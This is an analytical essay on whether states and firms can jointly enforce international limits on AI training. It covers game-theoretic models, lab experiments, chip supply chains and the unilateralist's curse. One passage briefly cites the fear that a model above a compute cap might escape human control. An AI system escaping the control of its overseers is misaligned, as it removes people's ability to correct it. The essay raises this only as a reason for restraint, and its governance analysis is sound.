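# How the Number of Capable Actors Limits Distributed Enforcement of AI Restraint

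## Shared enforcement of AI restraint and who counts as a capable actor

An AI restraint is an agreed limit on building or using advanced artificial intelligence. It can be mild or severe. In one of the futures that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches, rival countries restrict the size of new AI projects, either to slow the field down or to stop it altogether. Each signatory will want to know that the others are keeping the agreement, but no world government exists to check or to punish cheating. Proposals of this kind therefore mostly rely on distributed enforcement, in which the signatories monitor and punish one another.

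A shared flat shows how this differs from rule by a central authority. Suppose one of four tenants never washes up. If the landlord lives downstairs and can evict him, the other three can leave the matter to her. If she never visits, they have to notice whose pans are in the sink, agree that it matters, and respond themselves, for example by refusing to cook for him. That can work quite well among four people, but in a hostel kitchen with two hundred guests it is hard even to find out who left the pans.

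The number of actors who could break rules restraining AI ranges from one to many thousands, depending on what people choose to count. A common argument holds that distributed enforcement will fail for AI because so many actors could break the rules, whereas it worked for nuclear weapons and ozone-depleting gases partly because so few could. Parts of this argument are probably right, but all of it depends on how capable actors are counted.

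States have only a few ways to do what the three tenants do. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) describes two settings. In the ordinary one, which resembles most treaties, a violation might lead to sanctions or go before the United Nations Security Council. In a more favourable one, the signatories hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, and each can halt AI development by withholding its own key. Finke plans for the ordinary setting and expects material punishment to matter little there, with great powers complying mainly because a violation would damage their reputation. The Security Council adds little threat of punishment, since each of its five permanent members can veto measures against itself.

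### Training, running and the chips that both need

A modern AI model is a very long list of numbers called weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets these numbers. For a language model, a program has the model predict the next piece of a text, compares the prediction with the actual text, and adjusts the weights to make the next prediction slightly better. It repeats this an enormous number of times. Running the model, which engineers call inference, means using the finished weights to answer a question or carry out a task. Each answer needs only a tiny fraction of the arithmetic used in training.

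A FLOP is one arithmetic operation by a computer, and the total number of FLOP measures the size of a training run. According to *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023), the first model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP was GPT-4, which the company OpenAI released in 2023. AI chips are processors that perform huge numbers of these operations in parallel. People in the field often count them in "H100-equivalents", after a chip from the American company Nvidia.

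*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) uses these units in one of the most detailed proposals for restraint. The paper comes from researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to halt the development of AI far more capable than humans. The draft agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24, and leave smaller runs alone. It would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents outside a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

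The limits reinforce each other. An H100 performs very roughly 10^15 operations a second, so sixteen of them running at half that speed would need about four years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Anyone trying to cheat faster would need far more chips, and would therefore have far more hardware to hide. The ceiling is also low by current standards. Scher and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed it.

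### Trainers, runners and suppliers

A capable actor is a state, company, group or person able to do what the restraint forbids. If the restraint forbids building advanced models, the capable actors are trainers, who have the money, chips and skill to build them. If it forbids using or altering certain models, the capable actors are runners, who only need to obtain weights that someone else produced. Hardware suppliers serve both groups, and they become capable actors themselves when a restraint covers the sale of chips.

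The model gpt-oss-120B shows how much these counts can differ. Scher and colleagues estimate that OpenAI trained it with about 5 × 10^24 FLOP. At the speed assumed above, that would take a thousand H100s nearly four months. Some companies and governments could do that, but a typical university department could not. However, OpenAI published the weights for anyone to download, and the finished model fits on a single high-end chip, so most universities, many small firms and a fair number of hobbyists could run it. Far fewer actors can make the hardware. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*.

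In that brief, independent scientists argue that a system for verifying AI agreements would need the consent of fewer players because so few companies have the means to make or amass large collections of chips. Unlike data and algorithms, which are easy to copy, these chips are physical objects that outsiders can detect and sellers can withhold. It is unclear whether a few suppliers can stand in for the many developers who train models. The scientists warn that developers can rent computing capacity in another jurisdiction, and suppliers can do little about a model that people have already downloaded onto chips they own.

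### The argument in three premises

With the kinds of actor separated, the argument looks like this:

1. Restraint on nuclear weapons and on chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs, the refrigerant and spray-can gases that thin the ozone layer) held partly because few actors could break it.
2. Many more actors can, or soon will be able to, break a restraint on AI.
3. Enforcement among peers weakens as the number of capable actors grows.

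Therefore distributed enforcement of an AI restraint is likely to fail.

The small number of producers is only part of the explanation for the precedents. In the CFC case, the Climate Leadership Council's *An International Climate Success Story* recounts that the parties to the 1987 Montreal Protocol also banned trade with non-members. GESDA's *We Solved the Ozone Hole Problem 40 Years Ago* says the leading producers had substitutes close at hand and expected regulation to favour them. If these factors explain much of the outcome, the small number of producers explains less of it.

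In *AI and the A-bomb*, an article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Klyman and Piliero (2024) contrast AI with nuclear weapons. They write that intelligence agencies closely watch the few nuclear states, and that reactors, centrifuges and scientists are hard to move across a border unnoticed. AI development, by contrast, spans tens of firms and countries, and openly released models can go anywhere. As evidence that governments lack a monopoly, Klyman and Piliero point out that in 2023 firms built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two.

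That figure shows who was building models. It is weaker evidence of how many actors could break a restraint, because it counts models rather than makers, and one company can produce several in a year. A model can also be "notable" without being near the limit of what is possible. Klyman and Piliero do not go as far as the conclusion above. They accept that governments can control the supply of powerful chips, with the United States and China holding more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, and they expect agreements on behaviour to succeed where containment fails. Their example is the 2015 pledge by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks, made even though neither country could stop the other from acquiring the means to do so.

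Falling costs raise the same worry. *How Powerful AIs Get Cheap*, an essay on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that the high price of enriching uranium has limited nuclear production to a few states, and predicts that AI will not stay expensive in the same way. It compares AI to cryptography instead. In 1943 a codebreaking machine cost the US Navy $50,000, about $1 million in today's money, and for decades governments could control who had strong encryption. By the early 1990s personal computers could run it, and the controls collapsed over the following years. I give this comparison some weight for actors who run models, since copying a program is nearly free in both cases. It fits less well for those who train them, as long as leading models need large clusters of chips. The author, replying to a reader, still considers cooperation between the United States and China against the spread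 of dangerous AI likely.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put it more bluntly in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. He argued that the recipe for powerful AI is so simple that it almost emerges by itself from enough data and computation. He also argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on, because nobody has a meaningful way to enforce a halt. The first point supports the claim that many actors can build such systems, but the second would hold even if only one determined government stayed outside the agreement. People often treat these two worries as one, though they call for different remedies.

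By September Amodei had changed his position, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he called for slower improvement in AI capabilities. In a November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he took "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI" as given and concluded that the care each developer takes matters enormously. So a person can accept that there are many capable actors and still think some restraint is worth attempting.

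### Spread by stages

Some people who expect the number of capable actors to grow think major states will be able to afford a dangerous AI capability first, then smaller states and large companies, then smaller and smaller groups, and finally individuals, as happened with many earlier technologies. Each stage needs its own kind of enforcement. While only major states have the capability, an agreement among them is enough. Before other countries acquire it, states need non-proliferation agreements to keep it from spreading. Once companies and individuals can afford it, governments have to regulate and monitor them directly.

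Pilz and colleagues describe a mechanism for this. They write a model's performance as p = f_a(f_h(i)), where i is the money spent on computation, f_h converts money into operations, and f_a converts operations into performance. Both functions rise over time because chips get cheaper and algorithms get better. A given level of performance therefore costs less each year, which they call the access effect, and a given budget buys more performance each year, which they call the performance effect. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. In their illustration, a large investor reaches some "Capability X" first, a mid-sized company reaches it later, and an individual reaches it later still, by which time the large investor is well ahead.

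Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP today would require less than 10^22 in a little over four years, below the range that their draft treaty monitors. If the trend continued, consumer computers would eventually be enough. Scher and colleagues therefore want to restrict research on better algorithms as well as the size of training runs. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, argues that existing governance presupposes large computing facilities, and that smaller, decentralised models would be easier to train undetected. Falling requirements would thus increase the number of potential violators and make them harder to detect.

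The sequence describes who can train a model better than who can run one. A developer that publishes its weights lets everyone else skip the cost of training, and Pilz and colleagues stress that publication is irreversible. Individuals may then gain a capability soon after the company that pioneered it, with no intermediate stage. Brookings' *AI risks from non-state actors* already describes capabilities, including cyberattack, that once belonged to large state actors and that small groups or individuals may now have through AI tools. The order of the early stages also looks wrong, because companies have so far trained most leading models, even though major states could afford to.

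It is also hard to treat the whole sequence as a problem for distributed enforcement, because a government that polices companies and individuals on its own territory acts as a central ruler over them. Distributed enforcement then takes place among governments, each watching whether the others police their own territory properly. A world with ten thousand capable companies might need only a few dozen governments to enforce restraint on one another, provided that each can control what happens within its borders. That condition becomes very hard to meet when individuals run downloaded models at home.

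### Which number the argument needs

Whether to count states or firms therefore depends on whether states are held responsible for what their firms do. Klyman and Piliero suggest borrowing from the Outer Space Treaty, under which countries are responsible for the activities of their commercial entities. Amodei's September plan involves both firms and states. As described in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, each leading company would first give outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Because this last step is between states, the number of firms in the second step is little guide to how hard it would be.

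The number of capable actors also depends on whether "capable" means able to reach the frontier, the most capable models at a given time, or a fixed level of capability. Reaching the frontier has become more expensive. Pilz and colleagues estimate that training GPT-3 in 2020 cost about $4.6 million and put GPT-4 at a reported $100 million at most. But two years after GPT-3, another company claimed to match its performance for a tenth of the price. An agreement not to go beyond today's best models therefore has to bind the few actors who could, while a ban on building any model able to, say, design a pathogen has to cover a group that grows every year.

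A cap in FLOP falls between the two. Better algorithms do not help anyone exceed it, so the number of actors able to break the rule grows mainly as chips get cheaper and budgets get larger. But better algorithms do make the models under the cap more dangerous, so the agreement could fail to achieve its purpose even if every party complied.

The last choice is whether to count capable actors today or over the life of the agreement. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months, and that if the United States and China paused together without enforcing the halt elsewhere, the next closest actor would need perhaps a couple of years. Finke considers a state outside the agreement that is far behind and then acquires enough chips for a training run at the permitted limit. The fastest construction of a leading data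 centre so far took about four months, so Finke recommends that signatories be able to withdraw at four months' notice. This recommendation assumes that signatories can neither prevent nor foresee the outsider's purchase of chips. If they can do either, the outsider may not become a capable actor at all.

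## Why punishing violators gets harder as numbers grow

Suppose two countries agree to cap the size of their AI training runs. Each gets a benefit worth 14 a year if both keep to the cap, and 10 if neither does. If only one breaks it, the violator gets 18 and the other country gets 6. Each country is better off breaking the cap whatever the other does, since 18 beats 14 and 10 beats 6. But if both break it, each gets 10 instead of 14. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

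The dilemma is less severe if the countries face it every year. Suppose each keeps to the cap until the other breaches it, then abandons it for good. A violator gains 4 in the first year and loses 4 in every later year, so cheating benefits only a country that values each year less than half as much as the one before. This arrangement, called reciprocity, needs no central authority, but each side must be able to notice a breach and respond to it. Oye points out in *Explaining Cooperation under Anarchy* (1985) that governments sometimes can't respond for domestic reasons. For instance, weapons makers and defence planners tend to resist cancelling a weapon even when doing so would reciprocate a rival's restraint.

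### Three ways in which numbers hurt

Oye gives three reasons why cooperation gets harder as more parties join. One is that a deal is harder to reach. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, two governments had to avoid a nuclear war, and did. In 1914, governments had much more trouble even working out which of them mattered, what each wanted and what agreement would suit them all.

More parties also make it more likely that at least one government cares little about the future, is too weak at home to carry out a threat, or cannot tell compliance from cheating. Oye mentions pessimists' fear that nuclear deterrence becomes more likely to fail as more countries have the bomb.

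When one of two parties retaliates by breaking the rules itself, it harms the party that cheated, but when one of twenty does so, it also harms eighteen others who did nothing wrong. They may retaliate in turn, so a punishment meant to contain cheating could spread it. Oye compares this to the alliances of 1914, under which retaliating against one member amounted to retaliating against all.

Bargaining costs are probably the least serious of these problems for states trying to restrain AI, since some treaties already include nearly every country. A reckless party is a bigger worry, though how much damage it can do depends on whether it can build or run dangerous models. The punishment problem is harder to judge by intuition, so a formal model helps.

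### How many parties can credibly punish

Barrett (1997), in *A Theory of International Cooperation*, asks how many countries can sustain an agreement when the only penalty for cheating is that the others stop cooperating too. In Barrett's model, N identical countries repeatedly choose whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating costs a country c, and each cooperator creates a benefit b for every defector and d for every cooperator, including itself. If z countries cooperate, each defector therefore gets bz and each cooperator gets −c + dz. Barrett assumes that c is larger than d, so a country cooperating alone makes a loss, and that d is at least as large as b.

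Take three countries, with b = d = 3 and c = 4. Each country that cooperates loses 4 and creates a benefit of 3 for every country, itself included. If all three cooperate, each gets −4 + 3 × 3 = 5. A country that defects while the other two cooperate gets 3 × 2 = 6. If none cooperate, each gets 0.

Countries could agree that if anyone ever defects, everyone defects for ever. This deters patient countries, because none of them would give up a payoff of 5 a year to get 6 once. The same reasoning works for any number of countries. Game theorists have proved general results of this kind, called folk theorems, which on their own suggest that the number of countries hardly matters as long as all of them are patient enough.

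Barrett objects that governments can renegotiate after a breach. Each of the three countries would get 0 every year if the punishment continued, but 5 a year if they all resumed cooperation, so they will agree to resume it. A country thinking of cheating can foresee this, so the threat no longer deters it. Barrett therefore looks for a punishment that the punishers would still want to carry out when they are free to renegotiate. The best candidate is a milder rule called Getting-Even. A country that defected for a year has to cooperate for a year while the others defect, and then everyone cooperates again. In the example, the violator gets 6 in the year of the breach and −1 in the year of punishment, for a total of 5, compared with 10 if it had complied.

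So the violator would regret cheating if the others really punished it. But during the year of penance only the violator cooperates, and the two punishers get 3 each, when they could get 5 by forgiving it at once. They therefore have good reason to forgive it, and if they do, the violator gains from cheating. With only two countries, the injured party prefers to punish, because it gets 3 during the penance and only −4 + 3 × 2 = 2 under full cooperation.

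In general a punisher gets b while the violator makes amends, and −c + dN if everyone goes straight back to cooperating. The punishers have no reason to renegotiate if b is at least −c + dN, which rearranges to

N ≤ (b + c)/d.

Barrett works through three cases:

| b | d | c | (b + c)/d | Most countries that can sustain full cooperation | Numbers of countries for which the payoffs form a dilemma |
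|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 2.33 | 2 | 2 or more |
| 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 | 4 | 6 or 7 |
| 1 | 1 | 149 | 150 | 150 | 150 or more |

With the payoffs in the middle row, full cooperation always fails, because the dilemma arises only among six or seven countries and no more than four could resolve it. With those in the bottom row, 150 countries could sustain full cooperation, which is roughly how many there were in the mid-1980s, but each would gain only 1, because it gives up 149 to receive 150. With those in the top row, full cooperation would be worth 446 to each of the 150 countries, but they could not sustain it.

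The more countries gain from cooperating, the more they lose when they suspend cooperation to punish a violator. Barrett concludes that all the world's 200 or so countries can fully cooperate through a self-enforcing agreement (one that each party finds it worthwhile to join and keep) only when the total gain from doing so is small. This is discouraging for people who want AI restraint because they expect enormous gains from it.

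Barrett finds that having only a few countries punish while the rest keep cooperating doesn't raise the limit. The countries that keep cooperating lose the benefits that the punishers have stopped providing, so they would rather forgive the violator. Letting them compensate one another doesn't help either.

Barrett also considers a world in which every country honours whatever it signs, which is close to Finke's expectation that great powers would comply to protect their reputations. Even then, a country may have no reason to sign. With five countries and the payoffs in the top row, two countries sign and get 2 each, while the other three stay out and get 6 each. Whenever b equals d, the limit on full cooperation is the same as before.

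Barrett acknowledges that the model leaves out a good deal. It treats countries as identical, though they are far from it, and the formula is of little use for analyzing partial cooperation, which may be worth having. The model also assumes that every extra cooperator adds the same benefit, which fits pollution better than a technology that one actor could use to harm everyone. Barrett applies the theory only to relations between states, because companies that may legally cooperate can sign contracts that courts enforce. For AI, N should therefore be the number of governments, as long as those governments control their own companies.

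The penalty is probably the most artificial assumption. Under Barrett's rule, the law-abiding countries would punish a breach of an AI restraint by training forbidden models for a while themselves, which would be a very strange response if they thought those models were dangerous.

### Group size in the laboratory

Economists have tested the effect of numbers by having volunteers act as competing firms. Each firm chooses how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. The firms earn most if they all hold back, but each is tempted to produce a little more. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, compared markets with two to five firms. According to *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments*, a survey of such experiments, they found that output was closer to the collusive level with two firms than with four,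 and that more of the two-firm markets counted as collusive.

More practice does not seem to help larger groups sustain collusion. Oechssler, Roomets and Roth ran the game for 1,200 rounds. Pairs gradually learned to collude, but no market of four firms did so permanently, and average output in those markets stayed above the level theory predicts for firms that do not cooperate at all.

These results are hard to interpret because the temptation to cheat can change along with the number of firms. *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas* (Martínez-Martínez and Normann, 2025) reports an experiment designed to separate the two. In it, 142 people in Düsseldorf played in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. In the main version, used in half the sessions, players could only cooperate or defect, but they could switch at any moment. Everyone played 21 games, which ended at random after a minute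 on average.

In one set of games, the payoffs were the same as for the two countries with the training cap. Each player got 14 if everyone cooperated, 10 if nobody did, 18 as the only defector and 6 as the only cooperator, whether the group had two members or nine. In mixed cases, the payoff depended on the share of the others who cooperated. Players therefore needed no more patience in a large group than in a pair for cooperation to be worthwhile. Two other sets of games raised either the reward for defecting alone or the loss from cooperating alone, by the same amount for every group size.

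Across all three sets, people cooperated 57.2% of the time in pairs and 13.2% of the time in groups of nine, and the rate fell with each increase in group size. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate with experience. From the first seven games to the last seven, the cooperation rate rose by 29 percentage points in pairs and 45 in groups of three. Groups of four or more did not learn to cooperate, and seldom if ever did all their members cooperate at once.

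Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the decline to strategic uncertainty, their term for doubt about what the other players will do. If a player thinks each of the others has a 90% chance of cooperating, the chance that all of them will is 90% in a pair but about 43% (0.9^8) in a group of nine. This explanation is closer to Oye's worry about including one bad partner than to Barrett's about the burden of punishing. It applies even when the incentive to cheat stays the same.

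When the lone defector's payoff rose from 18 to 22, people cooperated less in groups of every size, and the remaining effect of group size was no longer statistically significant. Group size may matter less where the temptation to defect is already enough to ruin cooperation between two actors.

In a second version of the experiment, players could also choose any level of cooperation between none and full. They cooperated much less, even though the extra options might have let them build trust gradually. Oye recommends breaking a large disarmament into small steps so that a violator gains little from any single breach. That may still be good advice for governments, but the experiment suggests that people who are allowed to cooperate partially often use that option to give less.

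These percentages are best taken as evidence about the effect of group size when the parties cannot talk, inspect or punish selectively. Governments can do all three, so the percentages should not be read as forecasts for a treaty. The volunteers were anonymous and playing for between €10 and €18. In the larger groups they could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, so they could not have singled out a cheat even if the rules had given them a way to punish one. Talking seems to help even in the laboratory. Martínez-Martínez and Normann cite a similar experiment in which communication made it easier for players to coordinate.

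### Punishing only the violator

Exclusion is a more selective punishment. In *Outcasting*, the legal scholars Hathaway and Shapiro (2011) use the title word to mean denying lawbreakers the benefits of cooperation and membership. They are answering the charge that international law isn't real law because no police force enforces it. They find outcasting in medieval Iceland and in church law, and today in bodies as different as the World Trade Organization and the Universal Postal Union.

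Barrett's calculation changes if the other parties keep the restraint but punish a violator by refusing to trade with it. Each of them loses its trade with one country, and this loss need not grow with the number of parties, whereas the loss from suspending the whole agreement does. Barrett accepts this and credits trade sanctions with deterring countries from staying outside the ozone treaty.

Exclusion works only if the parties can withhold something the violator wants. *Choosing How to Cooperate* (Stone, Slantchev and London, 2008) models a leading state and smaller ones that contribute to a common project and can spend resources to shut non-contributors out of the benefits. If exclusion takes few enough resources, they use it and everyone contributes, because outsiders get nothing. But for some projects, exclusion would take too many resources. For example, nobody can keep the benefits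 of lower carbon emissions from a country that goes on polluting.

Safety from dangerous AI is also a public benefit, because a country that refuses to sign is still protected if the others hold back. To punish it, the signatories would have to withhold something else, such as chips, ordinary trade or access to the models they still permit. Hathaway and Shapiro recommend this kind of cross-penalty where a regime produces public benefits. They also say that one limit of outcasting is that it favours the powerful over the weak. Exclusion would hurt a small state that imports all its chips much more than it would hurt the United States or China.

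Excluding violators from a technology also gets harder as the number of suppliers grows. Oye notes that a single supplier who keeps selling can defeat an embargo on a critical technology. During the Cold War, Japan and the members of NATO tried to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet Union, which required every supplier to cooperate. An AI restraint with fifty potential violators and three suppliers of the necessary chips may be easier to enforce than one with five potential violators and thirty suppliers. Having few suppliers helps mainly against actors who still need to buy from them, and much less against people running downloaded models on chips they already own.

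Institutions can reduce the other problems that large numbers create. The countries restricting trade with the Soviet Union agreed on a list of banned goods through a committee called CoCom. The list defined what counted as a breach, so nobody had to retaliate over goods that were not on it. An AI agreement could do something similar by stating its limit in FLOP, which leaves less to argue about than a ban on "dangerous" models.

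Stone and colleagues model an institution as a way to speed up the response to cheating. Without one, states can change their behaviour only every other period, so a cheater gains for two periods before the others react. The institution cuts this to one period. In their model, the faster response makes smaller states willing to take part and lets the leading state ask for larger contributions. However, somebody has to take on the burden of setting up the institution, and Oye warns that this can itself require extraordinary cooperation.

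Another reply to the argument from numbers is that actors differ in size, so a few large ones can do the enforcing. This seems fairly persuasive for AI training. The United States and China hold most of the world's computing power, so an agreement between those two alone would cover most large training runs.

But a large leader's threat to stop contributing is hard to believe, because its own contribution matters so much to it. Stone and colleagues give the example of international aid, which the United States provided almost alone in the early Cold War. It could credibly make its contributions depend on its allies' only once their economies had become large relative to its own. Stone and colleagues also simulated worlds made up mostly of small states, where the states other than the leader had a combined size of 2. As the leader's size grew from 0.65 to 1, it asked for more, and the combined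 size of the states that joined it in contributing fell from 0.88 to 0.64.

How much free riding matters depends on whether the free riders can train a dangerous model. A small state that cannot train one can ignore the agreement without putting anyone at risk. If it can, the size of the two leading powers is less reassuring, because the small state's model could still cause harm.

### Is AI restraint a prisoner's dilemma?

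A prisoner's dilemma assumes that each actor would most like to break the restraint while everyone else keeps it. Many advocates of restraint reject that assumption. If AI far more capable than humans is as dangerous as Scher and colleagues fear, it would also threaten the country that built it. In the training-cap example, the lone violator's payoff might then fall from 18 to below the 14 it would get by complying.

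Oye describes one such game, Stag Hunt. A group of hunters can trap a stag if they all work together, but if one runs after a passing rabbit, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. A hunter who doubts the others will cooperate may therefore chase a rabbit too, even though they would all prefer a share of the stag to anything else. Similarly, a government might prefer that nobody build a dangerous AI model, but would build one itself if it expected a rival to do so.

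In this game the parties need reassurance more than punishment, but reassurance also gets harder as their number grows. Suppose general restraint is worth 4 to each actor, building alone is worth 3, building when at least one other actor builds is worth 2, and holding back while someone else builds is worth 0. Let q be the probability that all the others hold back. Holding back is then worth 4q on average and building is worth 3q + 2(1 − q), so an actor should hold back if q is above two-thirds. If it is 95% sure that each of the others will hold back, and their choices are independent, it should hold back with seven others (0.95^7 is about 0.70) but not with eight (0.95^8 is about 0.66). If it is 99% sure of each, it should hold back with up to forty others.

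The payoffs are invented, but the pattern does not depend on their exact values. Doubts about individual actors add up, so a level of trust that is enough for three parties may be far too low for thirty. But a modest improvement in trust allows a much larger group. If AI restraint is a Stag Hunt, good inspections could achieve a lot even without a credible threat of punishment.

Some people hold the stronger belief that an uncontrollable AI would be as disastrous for its builder as for everyone else. A government convinced of this gains nothing by joining a race. Oye calls a situation Harmony when self-interest leads everyone to the common good without any agreement. In Barrett's model, this happens when d, the benefit to each country of its own restraint, exceeds c, the cost, because a country then does better by cooperating even if no one else does. Barrett's pessimism thus applies to a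 middle range of cases. When b equals d, the maximum number of parties is 1 + c/d, which shrinks towards two as d rises towards c. Once d exceeds c, the dilemma disappears, and the remaining danger comes from actors who do not believe in the threat or think they can control the AI.

In the opposite case, which Oye calls Deadlock, at least one party prefers an open race to mutual restraint. A government might prefer the race because it expects to win or because it thinks the danger is imaginary. No agreement can then benefit both sides, so having only two parties does not help. Oye repeats the advice that an analyst who sees conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why cooperation failed. Amodei's claim in January that authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies stopped could describe a Deadlock as easily as a prisoner's dilemma.

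Reciprocity between two parties also fails if the first breach leaves the victim no later chance to retaliate. Oye gives the example of a surprise attack when attackers have the advantage, which changes what the victim can do afterwards. If the first country to build a very powerful model gained a lasting lead, its rivals might have no later opportunity to punish it.

It is unclear which of these games governments think they are playing, and the answer probably depends on the AI model. A slightly better coding assistant offers large profits at little risk to its builder, so a ban on one looks like a prisoner's dilemma. A ban on a system looks more like a Stag Hunt to those who believe that nobody knows how to control that system.

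Governments can also try to change how a rival sees its own interests. According to Oye, American negotiators in the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks attempted this by teaching their Soviet counterparts the logic of mutual assured destruction. Persuading a rival that a dangerous model would endanger its builder might do more for AI restraint than threatening a punishment that the other parties would be reluctant to carry out.

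## When a single violator is enough

More than 7,000 maple syrup producers in Quebec belong to a government-sanctioned cartel that accounts for over 90% of Canadian production. *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) describes how the cartel monitors its members' sales and can search a violator's sugar shack, impound the syrup and eventually seize the farm. If one producer sells a few barrels on the side, the price hardly moves, and the cartel can punish the offender afterwards.

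Keeping a secret is a single-breach restraint, meaning one that fails as soon as one actor breaks it successfully. According to *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016), probably only four governments knew the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb until the late 1970s, and each had decided not to divulge it. Then the staff of the magazine the *Progressive* pieced it together and published it. Punishing the magazine could not have made the mechanism secret again.

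Some AI restraints can survive a violation, while others fail at the first one. If countries cap training runs to slow down a commercial race, a company that trains a model twice the permitted size gains an unfair advantage, but the others can punish it and keep the cap. A ban on publishing the weights of a model that can help design a pathogen fails the first time somebody publishes them. Whether a restraint can survive a violation can also depend on why the parties want it. If they want the cap because they believe that any model above it might escape human control, one illegal training run could be enough to defeat its purpose.

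### The chance of at least one breach

Suppose that n actors could break a restraint, and that each has a probability q of doing so successfully in a given year. The chance that a particular actor does not is 1 − q. If the actors behave independently, the chance that none of them does is (1 − q)^n, so the chance of at least one successful breach is

1 − (1 − q)^n.

With q at 1%, which is only an illustration, the risk looks like this:

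| Capable actors | Chance of a breach in one year | Chance over ten years | q needed to hold the yearly chance at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9% | 60% | 0.11% |
| 50 | 40% | 99% | 0.02% |
| 500 | 99% | over 99.9% | 0.002% |

The last column shows how effective enforcement would have to be as the number of actors grows. If one actor in ten tries to break the restraint each year, the others would have to stop about 98.9% of attempts with nine actors, and 99.98% with 500, to keep the yearly risk of at least one success at 1%. An inspectorate is unlikely to know its own success rate that precisely, and even less likely to achieve one that high.

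The formula assumes that breaches are independent, but they would probably cluster, because a war scare or a newly published training method would tempt many actors at once. Suppose one year in ten is tense, each actor has a 10% chance of breaching in a tense year, and nobody breaches in a calm one. Each actor's average risk is still 1% a year, but the chance of at least one breach is about 10% a year, and about 65% over ten years, whether there are 50 actors or 500. In that case, preventing crises would reduce the risk far more than cutting the number of capable actors from 500 to 50.

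If actors differ and each has its own q, the chance of a breach is one minus the product of all the (1 − q) terms, which for small risks is close to the sum of the q's. If one reckless government has a 5% chance of a breach each year and eight careful ones have a 0.1% chance each, the yearly chance of at least one breach is 5.8%, mostly due to the reckless government. Adding 491 companies with a 0.001% chance each raises it only to 6.2%. In this case, neither the number of capable governments nor the total number of capable actors is a good guide to the risk.

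The value of q may also change. It may rise with n, since a fixed staff of inspectors has less time for each actor, or fall if the parties catch an early violator and this deters the rest. Nobody knows its true value. If q is equally likely to be 0 or 2%, the chance that at least one of nine actors breaches within ten years is 42% instead of 60%. A decade without a breach would then raise the probability that q is 0 from 50% to 86%.

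These corrections mostly lower the estimated risk, but they don't remove the problem. If the existing actors behave as before, adding another cannot lower the risk. How much it raises the risk, if at all, depends on how tempted the newcomer is to violate the restraint and how easily the others could stop it.

### The most optimistic actor decides

So far q could reflect greed, recklessness or desperation. Bostrom and colleagues show that good intentions can produce the same result. They consider a group of actors who all want what is best for everyone and can each take some step alone. None knows the step's true value, so each estimates it honestly but with some random error.

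For example, say five governments are deciding whether to build an AI model that would do more harm than good, with a true value of −1. Their estimates are −2.1, −1.3, −0.9, −0.4 and +0.3. The average is −0.88, close to the true value, and a majority vote would stop the project. But any government can act alone, so the fifth builds the model because its estimate is positive.

If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, a single government will mistake this harmful project for a good one 16% of the time. The chance that at least one makes the mistake is 29% with two governments, about 50% with four, 79% with nine and 97% with twenty. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse, after the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the value of the prize.

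A possible example comes from 1939, when the physicist Joseph Rotblat realised that splitting uranium could start an explosive chain reaction. He vowed to tell no one, and other scientists who realised this too may have done the same. When war broke out, he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and told colleagues, which set off the British atomic project. He later concluded that he had overestimated the German threat. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to judge whether he was wrong to speak.

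One remedy is for each actor to demand stronger evidence when more others could also act. In a version of the model where good and bad projects are equally common, an actor should go ahead only if its estimate of the project's value exceeds 0.54 when there are two actors, or 1 when there are four. Another remedy is to let one actor decide for all. In an earlier version of *The Unilateralist's Curse*, Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas (2013) calculate that even letting the tallest person decide would avoid much of the loss, because one person's errors are no more likely to favour action than inaction. They would rather have actors defer to laws and institutions, which for AI would mean something like a licensing body whose refusals every government accepts.

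An online essay, *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*, points out that Bostrom and colleagues concede that the historical record does not support their advice to conform. Another, *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed*, objects that people wrongly treat the curse as a flaw of collective action that applies to all agents. Both points seem fair. The percentages above also assume that each government errs independently. Governments that read the same research and consult the same experts will tend to make the same mistakes, and if their errors were identical, the chance that any of the twenty goes ahead would be 16% again.

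The first government to build a dangerous model is likely to be one that underestimates the danger. Persuading every government that such a model threatens its own builder is therefore less likely to work as the number of capable governments grows, because even the most sceptical one has to be persuaded.

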